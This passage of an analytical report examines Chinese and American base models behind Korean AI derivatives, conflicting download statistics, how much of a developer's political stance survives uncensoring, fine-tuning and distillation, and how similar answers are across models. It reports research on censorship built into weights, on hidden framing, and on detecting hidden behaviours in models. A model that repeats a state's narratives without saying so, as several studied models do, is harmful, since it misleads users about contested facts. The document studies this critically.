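Between January and August 2026, Korean accounts on Hugging Face published 1,845 generative language models adapted from existing ones. Of these, 49.3% started from a Chinese model, 35.9% from an American one and 14.9% from a Korean one. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports these figures from a study by Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, for the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea.

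In 2023 the American share was 79.5% and the Chinese share 1.2%. The Chinese share rose to 7.2% in 2024 and 22.0% in 2025, then more than doubled in 2026. Nearly all of it belongs to one company, whose Qwen models were the base for 864 of the 1,845 models, or 46.8%. Google's Gemma had 14.7%, Llama 13.8%, LG's Exaone 9.3% and Kakao's Kanana 2.7%. DeepSeek, which is much better known in Korea than Qwen, was the base for 19.

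The practical reasons Choi gives are that Qwen comes in many sizes, supports 119 languages and has plenty of tools and worked examples. Price matters too, though less than the headline figures imply. *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Chinese models' output was priced at about one thirty-fourth of the rate for comparable top models, but completing a whole set of benchmark tests still cost about a quarter as much.

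That headline overstates the data by calling the derivatives "services", since a model on Hugging Face may be a student's weekend project. Choi also examined what the public and companies use, and found much less sign of Chinese AI. *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중* (이, 2026) reports that in July 2026 none of Korea's ten most used chatbot apps was Chinese, and the public code of 36 major companies didn't mention Chinese models. *韩智库报告*, by 李 and 唐 (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that none of the 102 smaller companies that answered a survey said they used Chinese AI services, though 14 of 57 individual developers' code collections involved Chinese models.

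Surveys and app rankings can miss a base model, however, because a service built on Qwen doesn't have to carry Qwen's name. An official at a Korean AI start-up told Moon that the company mainly used Qwen and DeepSeek for its high-traffic services. Naver Cloud, one of Korea's largest technology companies, lost its place in a government programme for home-grown models because it had used components from Qwen, which its users could not easily have known.

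The Korean case also shows that having a copy of a model gives only limited control over it. According to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, the Chinese developers Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax had by December 2026 excluded South Korea from the territories where some of their open-weight licences allow use. A broadcaster or a bank is unlikely to build on a model it has no legal right to use. Hobbyists may be less worried, so restrictive licences probably reduce the number of large organisations building on open models more than the number of individuals.

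### Why the counts disagree

Published figures for China's share of downloads range from about a sixth to more than half. The table compares three of them. The last row uses Lambert and Brand's totals of 1.15 billion downloads for Chinese models, 723 million for American ones and 2.04 billion overall.

| Source | Models counted | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All types, under a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
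| Hugging Face | Models on its site | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

The American figure in the second row comes from daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. The first two sources nearly agree about China's position relative to the United States, with a Chinese lead of 8% in one and 12% in the other. They differ mainly in the share of downloads they assign to neither country. Longpre and colleagues put 58% under individuals with no stated country and international online groups, which would include a compressed copy of Qwen uploaded by a volunteer. The second row leaves only 22.5% for everyone outside the two countries. Hugging Face may have assigned many such copies to the country of the base model, as it did for popular derivatives in a chart in its *One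 Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*.

Lambert and Brand get a higher figure because they track only the major developers' language models, which leaves out older American models for sorting text and images that still attract a lot of traffic. Their figure is the most relevant of the three for written answers, but it can't show independent developers' share because it hardly includes them.

Counts of derivatives vary for similar reasons. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model its publisher had tagged with Qwen's name. In August Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count for that month. Download totals differ even more. Fortune reported over 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, and *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers'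 new releases* (Ma, 2026) cites a Chinese ministry's figure of more than 10 billion for all Chinese open models. Lambert and Brand's total for China, up to March, is about a ninth of the ministry's figure. They count only downloads of selected models from Hugging Face, while other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, also distribute models.

The widely repeated claim that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of downloads is probably a mistake. It appears in Hugging Face's March report, which says these models are 0.01% of the total, and the Open Source Initiative cites nearly the same figures as evidence of centralised design decisions. Longpre and colleagues also found 49.6%, but their sample combined the top 200 models from each of 265 weeks, which comes to 2,875 different models. The match to the decimal point suggests that someone mistook the weekly 200 for the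 whole sample. If so, downloads are still very concentrated, but among about fourteen times as many models.

### Why downloads are weak evidence about belief

Even a perfect count of downloads is a poor measure of influence over what people think, partly because software makes many of the downloads. Developers set up automatic tests that fetch a model every time they change their code, and they tend to pick small models because those load quickly. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with under 1 billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads, and that no model released in 2026 had entered the top 25 by August. Automatic downloads help to explain both findings. Longpre and colleagues' one-year filter reduces the problem but can't remove it, since programs download new models too.

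Many popular models also do not generate answers to questions. An embedding model, for example, turns a text or picture into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare it with others. A newspaper might use one to find old articles on conscription, and a shop might use one to recommend shoes. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues examined by hand, models that encode text or images made up about half of downloads. These models may affect opinion by influencing which articles a reader finds, but they do not produce text that could express a view.

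The opposite error, undercounting use, may be larger. A company can download a model once, copy it to thousands of its own servers and use it to answer millions of people's questions a day. Hugging Face records one download, the same as for a student who tries the model and deletes it. Lambert and Brand acknowledge this and add that cloud services also keep their own copies. Download counts may therefore barely reflect a model's most influential uses.

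Lambert and Brand argue that the available measures of use show the same trends as downloads, which is true for countries but much less so for individual developers. Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, in line with the shift in downloads and derivatives. But Llama was still second in cumulative downloads when it had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten, and Xiaomi accounted for more than a quarter of the tokens with few downloads.

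Token counts aren't a reliable guide to audiences either. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because the service has a limited range of customers and attracts traffic mainly for models that are hard to get elsewhere. Token counts don't distinguish a programmer's request to fix code from a voter's question about a candidate. The figures above also cover only open models. Longpre and colleagues cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue in which closed models account for 80% of use and 95% of revenue, so open models' combined share of the public's attention may be fairly small.

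### How many hands and how many bases

The data is good enough to support the first premise. Tens of thousands of repositories have substantial downloads, and in South Korea alone Choi found 1,993 accounts that had published language models. No developer of a closed model lets that many outsiders change its weights freely. However, they build on far fewer base models. The effective number of bases for new language-model derivatives worldwide was about two in February 2026. In Korea it was between three and four, based on a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 0.27.

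Which of these numbers matters more depends on pass-through, *p*. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of the 1,845 Korean models has an equal audience and a different owner. Dividing the influence between base developers and modifiers, as in the earlier examples, gives

HHI = 0.27*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/1,845.

If 1,845 separately owned models have equal audiences and their modifiers replace the base's stance entirely, the effective number of players is 1,845. That number falls to about 320 if a tenth of the base's stance survives (*p* = 0.1), about 15 if half survives (*p* = 0.5), and fewer than four if all of it survives (*p* = 1). Real audiences are much less equal, which would lower the 1,845 figure most.

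## How much of the original developer's outlook survives modification

The second premise of the argument that open release spreads influence is that people with copies of a model change its answers on contested matters. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking a model and an altered copy of it the same contested questions. They find that refusals to discuss a subject are fairly easy to remove, but that the model's way of describing the subject often survives, especially if the person altering the model wasn't looking for it.

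### Where a stance can sit

A chatbot that declines to discuss conscription may have learned to do so in pretraining or post-training, or may be following its system prompt. The company running it may also use a filter, a separate program that checks questions and answers and blocks some of them. In that case, the model may have written a good answer that the user never saw.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a restriction in a provider's software binds only that provider's service, while a restriction in the weights accompanies every copy. System prompts and filters are part of the software, so someone who downloads an open model doesn't get the developer's versions of them. Pass-through therefore concerns only what pretraining and post-training put into the weights.

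A test through a company's own app can't separate these layers. *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, tries to separate them by testing GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was asked the same questions in Z.ai's own chat and through OpenRouter, a third-party service. One question was whether 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, was a massacre, and the answer through OpenRouter began with "Yes".

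Tests run through OpenRouter can also be skewed, because the companies that host models there may add their own system prompts. Downloading the weights and running them on one's own servers is more reliable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), but it assessed the model's abilities, security and safeguards and did not test for political censorship.

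### Why most of the evidence concerns Chinese models

Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a research institute in Bratislava, describes how companies must prove that they comply. Before a public launch, a company submits 2,000 test questions. The model must either refuse or answer within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and it may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

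Such rules make Chinese models unusually easy to study. A researcher can look up the official position on Taiwan, check whether a model repeats it, and ask a similar question about New Zealand as a control. Nobody has published a list of what Meta or Google wants its models to say about conscription, so a researcher who suspects a slant first has to decide what an unslanted answer would be. The amount of evidence about Chinese models is therefore a poor guide to whether other developers' models have a stance.

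Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some of the answers the Chinese models did give were badly wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

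Decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, so Pan and Xu asked the questions in English too, to check whether the gap simply reflected what people write in Chinese. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. Both results suggest that companies restricted these subjects on purpose, though Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove regulation was the cause.

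Liu and colleagues used a sharper test, changing only the country in each request. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse help with political activity in China than with the same activity in a foreign or fictional country. They were also cautious about helping to organise gatherings in support of the government, which fits a long-standing finding that Chinese censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. The difference between countries also appeared in open-weight models, so some of it may well come from the weights, although these experiments can't separate the effect of the weights from that of other layers of the system.

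### Refusals and stock answers

DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of a political restriction built into a model's weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models didn't treat as harmful. R1 refused outright in fewer than 3% of these cases and gave a stock statement favourable to China in the rest. Asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. It did this even when people ran it on their own computers, where DeepSeek couldn't filter its answers.

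Much of this behaviour probably comes from a late stage of training. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13% of the same prompts. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the models, because Naseh and colleagues kept only the prompts that R1 censored.

To train the censorship out of R1, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and wrote 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. The retrained model, R1 1776, showed none of the censorship patterns when tested on 10,030 prompts.

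R1 1776 wasn't necessarily more accurate than the original R1. Naseh and colleagues found a way to prompt the original into answering nearly all the questions, then asked an OpenAI model to judge which version's answers were more factually accurate. The judge preferred the original's answers 58% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests, which he was not. An AI judge can itself be wrong about Chinese history, but the result suggests that people who modify a model to remove its developer's stance can introduce new errors.

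Almost none of R1's stance seems to survive distillation. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on about 800,000 samples produced with R1. Naseh and colleagues gave these models the same 10,030 prompts and found censorship in 0.15% to 0.30% of the answers.

A company called CTGT reported a similar result in July 2026, described in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). CTGT trained a model for financial work on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a question about China with a similar question that didn't mention China. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while CTGT's model said the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

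CTGT's test covers only one pair of models and doesn't show why the censorship didn't carry over. CTGT also sells distilled models, which gives it a commercial interest in reassuring customers about distillation, although it says these models don't derive from Chinese ones.

Another experiment by Naseh and colleagues suggests an explanation. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and added a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With ten of these, the model censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5%, while its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. The censorship also spread to some other subjects that are sensitive in China.

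Distillation can pass on a stance very efficiently if the copied answers touch on the contested subject. A bank that distils a model to price options will probably never collect an answer about Taiwan, but a newspaper that distils one to discuss the news could easily collect 30, and the new model would still pass the newspaper's usual quality tests.

### Framing without refusals

R1's stock answers are easy to spot because they read like official statements. A model can also give a fluent, relevant answer that adopts a government's account without saying so, for instance by describing detention facilities in Xinjiang as vocational training centres.

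Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, scored refusals and state-aligned framing separately. They tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, using pictures and questions on politically sensitive subjects. Across four generations of Qwen's models, refusals fell while state-aligned framing rose. The generations also differ in size and partly in design, so the cause is uncertain. Whatever the cause, someone modifying the models who checked only for refusals would conclude that the newest were the least censored. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) makes the same criticism of refusal counts and reports that four models handled identical sensitive prompts in Chinese in four completely different ways.

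*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) directly tests whether a model keeps its stance after being modified to stop refusing requests. Volunteers publish copies of many open models modified in this way, usually labelled "uncensored". Someone in Taiwan might reasonably expect such a copy of a Chinese model to describe Taiwan without Beijing's framing. Ju-Chun Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and says openly that the study treats Taiwan's constitutional position as correct. Its scores therefore measure how close a model is to that position, rather than accuracy by a neutral standard.

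Ko compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American chip company NVIDIA, with uncensored copies of each. The models had to say yes or no to each statement in 22 opposing pairs. Sixteen pairs were about Taiwan's sovereignty, three were about the 1989 crackdown, and three were controls with similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

Ko asked everything in English, in the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. The two Chinese versions had the same wording. A model scores +1 if it always accepts Taiwan's side and rejects Beijing's, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it doesn't distinguish between them. The table shows the scores on sovereignty.

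| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Bolt | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, uncensored | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, uncensored | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, uncensored, with a system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

Qwen refused to give 23 of 27 answers to open questions about 1989, while a copy modified to remove its refusals refused none. On a separate set of statements about 1989, the modified copy scored between 0.42 and 0.67, up from about zero for the original. The copy also moved towards Taiwan's side on sovereignty, but it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional characters, 0.98 in Simplified and 0.80 in English. Some of its answers used the Chinese government's terms for the events of 1989, such as "political turmoil",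 without attributing them.

NVIDIA's original model refused in only one of 243 open answers, so there were almost no refusals to remove, and the uncensored copy's stance was nearly the same. But the copy answered yes more often to everything. In Traditional characters, the probability that it would call Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51, but on one question the probability that it would call Taiwan part of the People's Republic also rose, from 0.42 to 0.60. Someone who had asked only one of these questions would have reported a political shift in one direction or the other. Ko made this mistake in a small pilot, and the larger experiment corrected it.

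Whether the text was in Simplified or Traditional characters mattered far more than the editing. The original NVIDIA model's probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China was 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 for the same statement in Traditional. The model did equally well in both scripts on control questions about other countries, so it has no general difficulty with Simplified Chinese.

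Ko suspects that models use the script as a cue to what kind of text they are processing. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, 14.5% of the Simplified ones that mentioned Taiwan used Beijing's political vocabulary, compared with 3.9% of the Traditional ones. Ko's explanation is plausible but unproven, because the sample isn't either company's training data. NVIDIA's documentation also lists Chinese models among the sources of its post-training data, and Ko can't tell whether that contributed.

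The last row of the table shows that a short system prompt was enough to override all this. In four sentences, Ko told the uncensored Qwen that its user was in Taiwan, that Taiwan is a sovereign state, and that it could explain Beijing's claims but not state them as fact. The scores jumped to nearly +1 in both scripts and in English. The prompt more or less supplied the answers to the test, so the result shows whether the model follows instructions rather than what it knows, and Ko thinks a prompt with the opposite claims would probably have worked too. But control over the answers depends on whether the model follows instructions, so a distributor can apparently get the stance it wants with a paragraph of text.

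Ko's exact figures depend heavily on wording. Calling the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" instead of "Taiwan" raised every model's average score. It also cut the uncensored Qwen's agreement that the state belongs to the People's Republic to 0.33 in Traditional characters and 0.09 in English, though it remained at 0.80 in Simplified. The experiment covers only one heavily compressed version of each model.

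### Models from American developers

Other American models besides NVIDIA's also answer questions about Taiwan differently depending on the language. Ko had earlier put ten questions to 17 models in Traditional Chinese and English, and *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports that 15 of them, including several American ones, answered inconsistently. The later paper criticises the scoring rules used, because they could fail an answer merely for reporting or denying Beijing's claim. Other researchers, using different methods, also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

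These studies still judge American models by how they treat Chinese issues. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) instead asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages about political figures. It counted refusals and answers that left out or played down important facts. It found some of this behavior in models from every region, which mostly suited the audience in the provider's home country.

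Researchers can also look for a stance inside a model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B without specifying in advance what to look for. They found a pattern of activity in Qwen linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and censorship rose or fell as they strengthened or weakened it. They also found a pattern in Llama linked to American exceptionalism, and strengthening it made the model assert that America was superior.

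Researchers found a similar Communist Party pattern in a model that DeepSeek had made from Qwen3-8B. This is consistent with the idea that derivatives inherit a stance, but DeepSeek's own training could have introduced or reinforced the pattern. Llama's pattern may matter just as much for public belief, since people have built tens of thousands of derivatives on Meta's models. None of these studies checks how many of those derivatives still have Llama's pattern.

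### What modifiers look for

Perplexity and Ko both changed a model's stance cheaply, and both knew which stance they wanted to change. Most people who modify a model have other goals. The coding company Cursor, for example, used Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 as the base for a model that writes software, according to Albergotti. The Korean start-ups that build on Qwen chose it largely for its price and convenience. Someone training a model to read invoices has no reason to test its answers about Tiananmen Square, and probably no reason to care about them.

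Ugandan developers fine-tuned Qwen-3 to build a public chatbot that serves people in a local language. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the China Media Project, a research group, found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. The softening may have come from Qwen or from the developers' training data.

A model's stance can extend well beyond the subjects that motivated it. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On sensitive topics such as human rights or political opposition, Kimi K2.5 stopped discussing the country in question and recited Chinese government positions in about a third of its English answers, whether or not the country was friendly to China. A developer in Kenya or Estonia who expected censorship only on questions about China would miss this.

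Even developers who care about a model's original outlook may test for it in the wrong language. CAISI evaluated another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025 and found that it went along with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, it was about as censored as an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI found that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did.

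The gap between English and Mandarin was even wider for GLM-5, the predecessor of the Z.ai model that CAISI assessed in 2026. On the ten most sensitive topics in the CEIAS experiment, Chinese official messaging replaced much of the proper answer in 8% of English responses and 62% of Mandarin ones. For Qwen 3.5, the figure was about 14% in both languages, so a developer can't assume a gap of any particular size. CEIAS used an AI model to score the answers and asked each question only once. It also accessed the models through OpenRouter, so its figures describe the models as served there and may not describe the weights alone.

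Ko's earlier study seems to contradict these results, because DeepSeek and Qwen did worse on Taiwan in English than in Chinese. The script may explain the difference. Ko wrote the Chinese questions in Traditional characters, and in the later experiment the original Qwen also scored higher in Traditional Chinese than in English, and lowest in Simplified Chinese. Two newspapers could therefore build on the same model and reach different conclusions about it if one in Taipei tested it in Traditional characters and one in Singapore tested it in Simplified.

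Even NVIDIA, which has far more resources than most developers who modify models, tested its model for unwanted bias only in English, according to the documentation that Ko quotes. The model agreed with Beijing's claim to Taiwan with a probability of 0.03 in English, so this testing would not have revealed a problem.

Tools for finding an unknown stance in a model are at an early stage. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a trusted model to imitate the internal activity of a suspect one on ordinary questions, then look for other questions on which the two still differ. When they tried this on Qwen2.5 with 518 groups of questions on varied subjects, the method ranked the groups related to Chinese censorship far higher than chance would. Such a test is feasible for a large company but probably not for a local newspaper.

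Finding a stance may not be enough to remove it. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. That is hard to reconcile with Perplexity's complete success with R1 1776. One possible explanation is that Naseh and colleagues checked the model only for refusals and stock answers, so subtler framing could have survived uncounted.

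### Estimates of pass-through

Several of these experiments allow a rough estimate of pass-through, *p*. In the table, *p* is the altered model's result divided by the original's, which assumes that a model with none of the original stance would score zero.

| Original and altered model | What the researchers counted | Original | Altered | Rough *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R1 1776 (Naseh and colleagues) | Censored answers to selected prompts | 100% | 0% | 0 |
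| R1 and its distilled models (Naseh and colleagues) | Censored answers to selected prompts | 100% | 0.15–0.30% | Under 0.01 |
| Qwen and its uncensored copy (Ko) | Refusals among 27 answers on 1989 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen and its uncensored copy (Ko) | Answers, out of 243, with a phrase such as "an inalienable part of China" | 166 | 115 | 0.69 |
| Qwen and its uncensored copy (Ko) | Average agreement with Beijing's side, in Simplified Chinese | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

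In the table, the same edited Qwen model has a pass-through of 0 for refusals, which disappeared, and 0.77 for agreement with Beijing, most of which remained. Anyone who quotes a single figure for how much of a developer's stance survives therefore has to say what they measured.

These figures also come from unusual derivatives, most of which were made to remove censorship. None of these studies measures how much of a base model's outlook survives in ordinary derivatives. A researcher could measure this fairly simply by putting the same opposing statements to a few hundred popular derivatives and their base models, in the language each derivative's users speak. The statements should cover more than China, because American and French models also have stances that their derivatives could inherit.

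Until someone measures pass-through, the best guess is that it is high on subjects the model's modifier never thought about and can be close to zero on the few they did. A Taiwanese newspaper with a chatbot built on Qwen would surely rewrite its answers about Taiwan, but might never learn what the chatbot says about elections in Kenya. Pass-through doesn't need to be very high to matter. If ten distributors switch from independent models to a shared base model, concentration rises once pass-through (*p*) exceeds 0.18.

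## Why models from different developers give similar answers

Two assistants may give the same answer about conscription because they run on the same base model. But models that rival companies trained separately also give similar answers, apparently without anyone planning it. A Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) based on ownership cannot measure this similarity between companies' models.

### A hundred owners or a hundred answers

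A hundred AI assistants could each have a different owner and 1% of a country's audience, yet all give the same answer when asked whether to bring back conscription. If one company owned all hundred, they could still give a hundred different answers.

The HHI calculated from owners' shares is 0.01 in the first country and 1 in its neighbour. The HHI calculated from the shares of each answer is 1 in the first country and 0.01 in its neighbour. The neighbour's company could have every assistant there oppose conscription within a day, while an owner in the first country could change only one assistant and would have to persuade 99 competitors to change the rest.

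Someone who can steer what AI models say may use that influence to shape public belief. Unplanned similarity between models can also do harm, even if every owner is honest. If a hundred assistants all leave out the cost of conscription, nobody who compares two of them will notice the omission, and no single company can correct it in all of them. Similarity can also be good, since all hundred should give the same date for a referendum.

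### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop variety, which exposes every field to the same disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed it with a model in which two firms hire from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own human assessor or an algorithm that is more accurate than either assessor. Each firm gains by using the algorithm, but if both use it, their hires can be worse on average than if both had relied on their assessors. This is because both firms then use the same ranking and share its mistakes, whereas with separate assessors, an applicant misjudged by one firm is assessed independently by the other.

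This shows that a loss is possible, but it may not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no serious risk to overall welfare. The parallel for public belief would be a population in which everyone replaces a fallible newspaper with a better-informed assistant. Each person would make fewer errors, but nobody would be left to point them out because everyone would share them.

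Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea to separate systems that share parts. They found that sharing training data reliably made the systems' outcomes more alike, while sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended on how people adapted it.

### The same wrong answers

Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so mistakes are a better test of independence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with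 13% by chance.

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models and found that, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. One Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although no public information links the two.

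Shared errors limit what a user gains by consulting several assistants. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Some evidence suggests that open models add independent opinions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on judging which of two answers was better. The correlation between the errors of leading models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as between Google's own models (0.40). Between a leading model and an open-weight one, it was only 0.07. However, the open-weight models were less accurate on this test. If Kim and colleagues are right that more accurate models share more errors, open models' errors may become more like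 those of leading models as open models improve.

### Questions with many good answers

The best-known study of similarity, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), gave more than 70 open and closed models 100 requests that have no single right answer, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. It scored the similarity of responses with an embedding model, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Responses from different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, while random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3, which is open, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's closed model, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise an imaginary phone case.

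Random pairs are a weak comparison, because any two texts about phone cases will resemble each other more than either resembles a text about religion. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that responses to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity even if they expressed different ideas. Some excess similarity remained, but much less than the original comparison implied. They also ran a small pilot to see how similar people's answers would be, but suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models.

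For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of 96 categories, such as trees, tools and fruits. Asking for single words avoids the problem of scoring how similar answers are. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, compared with 31% of first answers in a survey of American students from about 2004. With each model's most frequent answer counted once, the models gave the equivalent of 2.2 equally common answers per category, compared with 8.9 for the students. A more varied group of people would probably have widened the gap.

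Parikh's tests included six models that hobbyists had modified, many to give them a persona. Their answers matched other models' answers about half as often as the leading American models' answers did. But most of this difference disappeared when Parikh set models to give only their most likely answer. The modified models apparently choose more randomly among the usual answers rather than preferring different ones.

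### Politics and facts

Models also gave similar answers to political questions, for which their answers about trees and phone cases may be a poor guide. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. The models clustered a little to the left of the centre of parliament, with no detectable difference between open and closed models or between countries of origin. The main models from 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3%) than politicians from the same party did (88.6%).

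But the similarity in questionnaire answers largely disappeared when Barmettler asked eight leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. When asked in German, xAI's Grok voted yes on 6% of them and Meta's Llama on 65%.

Other tests also find political differences. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave the same answer on several contested issues, but answers from DeepSeek and Mistral supported Russia's claim to the Kuril Islands while the others supported Japan's. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) found that models from different regions gave different assessments of political figures, as did some models from different American companies.

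The language of a question may affect the answer more than the choice of model does. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 political topics and found that changing the language shifted the position a model presented as neutral about three times as much as changing the model did. The shifts were similar across models. Two people who ask different assistants in the same language may therefore get more similar answers than a bilingual person who asks one assistant in two languages.

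On factual subjects, models make a narrow but growing range of claims. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 ways and split the answers into 70 million claims. Newer models generally made a wider range of claims, but even the most varied, GPT-5, produced the equivalent of 2,621 equally common claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 pages of a Google search. Giving models web pages to read before they answered increased the range considerably, and distributors can do this without changing the weights.

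### Where the similarity comes from

Overlapping training data is the most obvious cause. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) notes that many developers use the same large collections of web text, especially those derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes an experiment suggesting that models acquire many of their shared preferences during pretraining, when they learn from this text. The researchers started with a Llama model that had only been pretrained, then fine-tuned it on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors about subjects unrelated to time. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model most often used a river, which appeared in none of the 30. Adding an example that compared time to a sandwich made little difference, and the researchers had to repeat it five to seven times before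 the model picked up the comparison.

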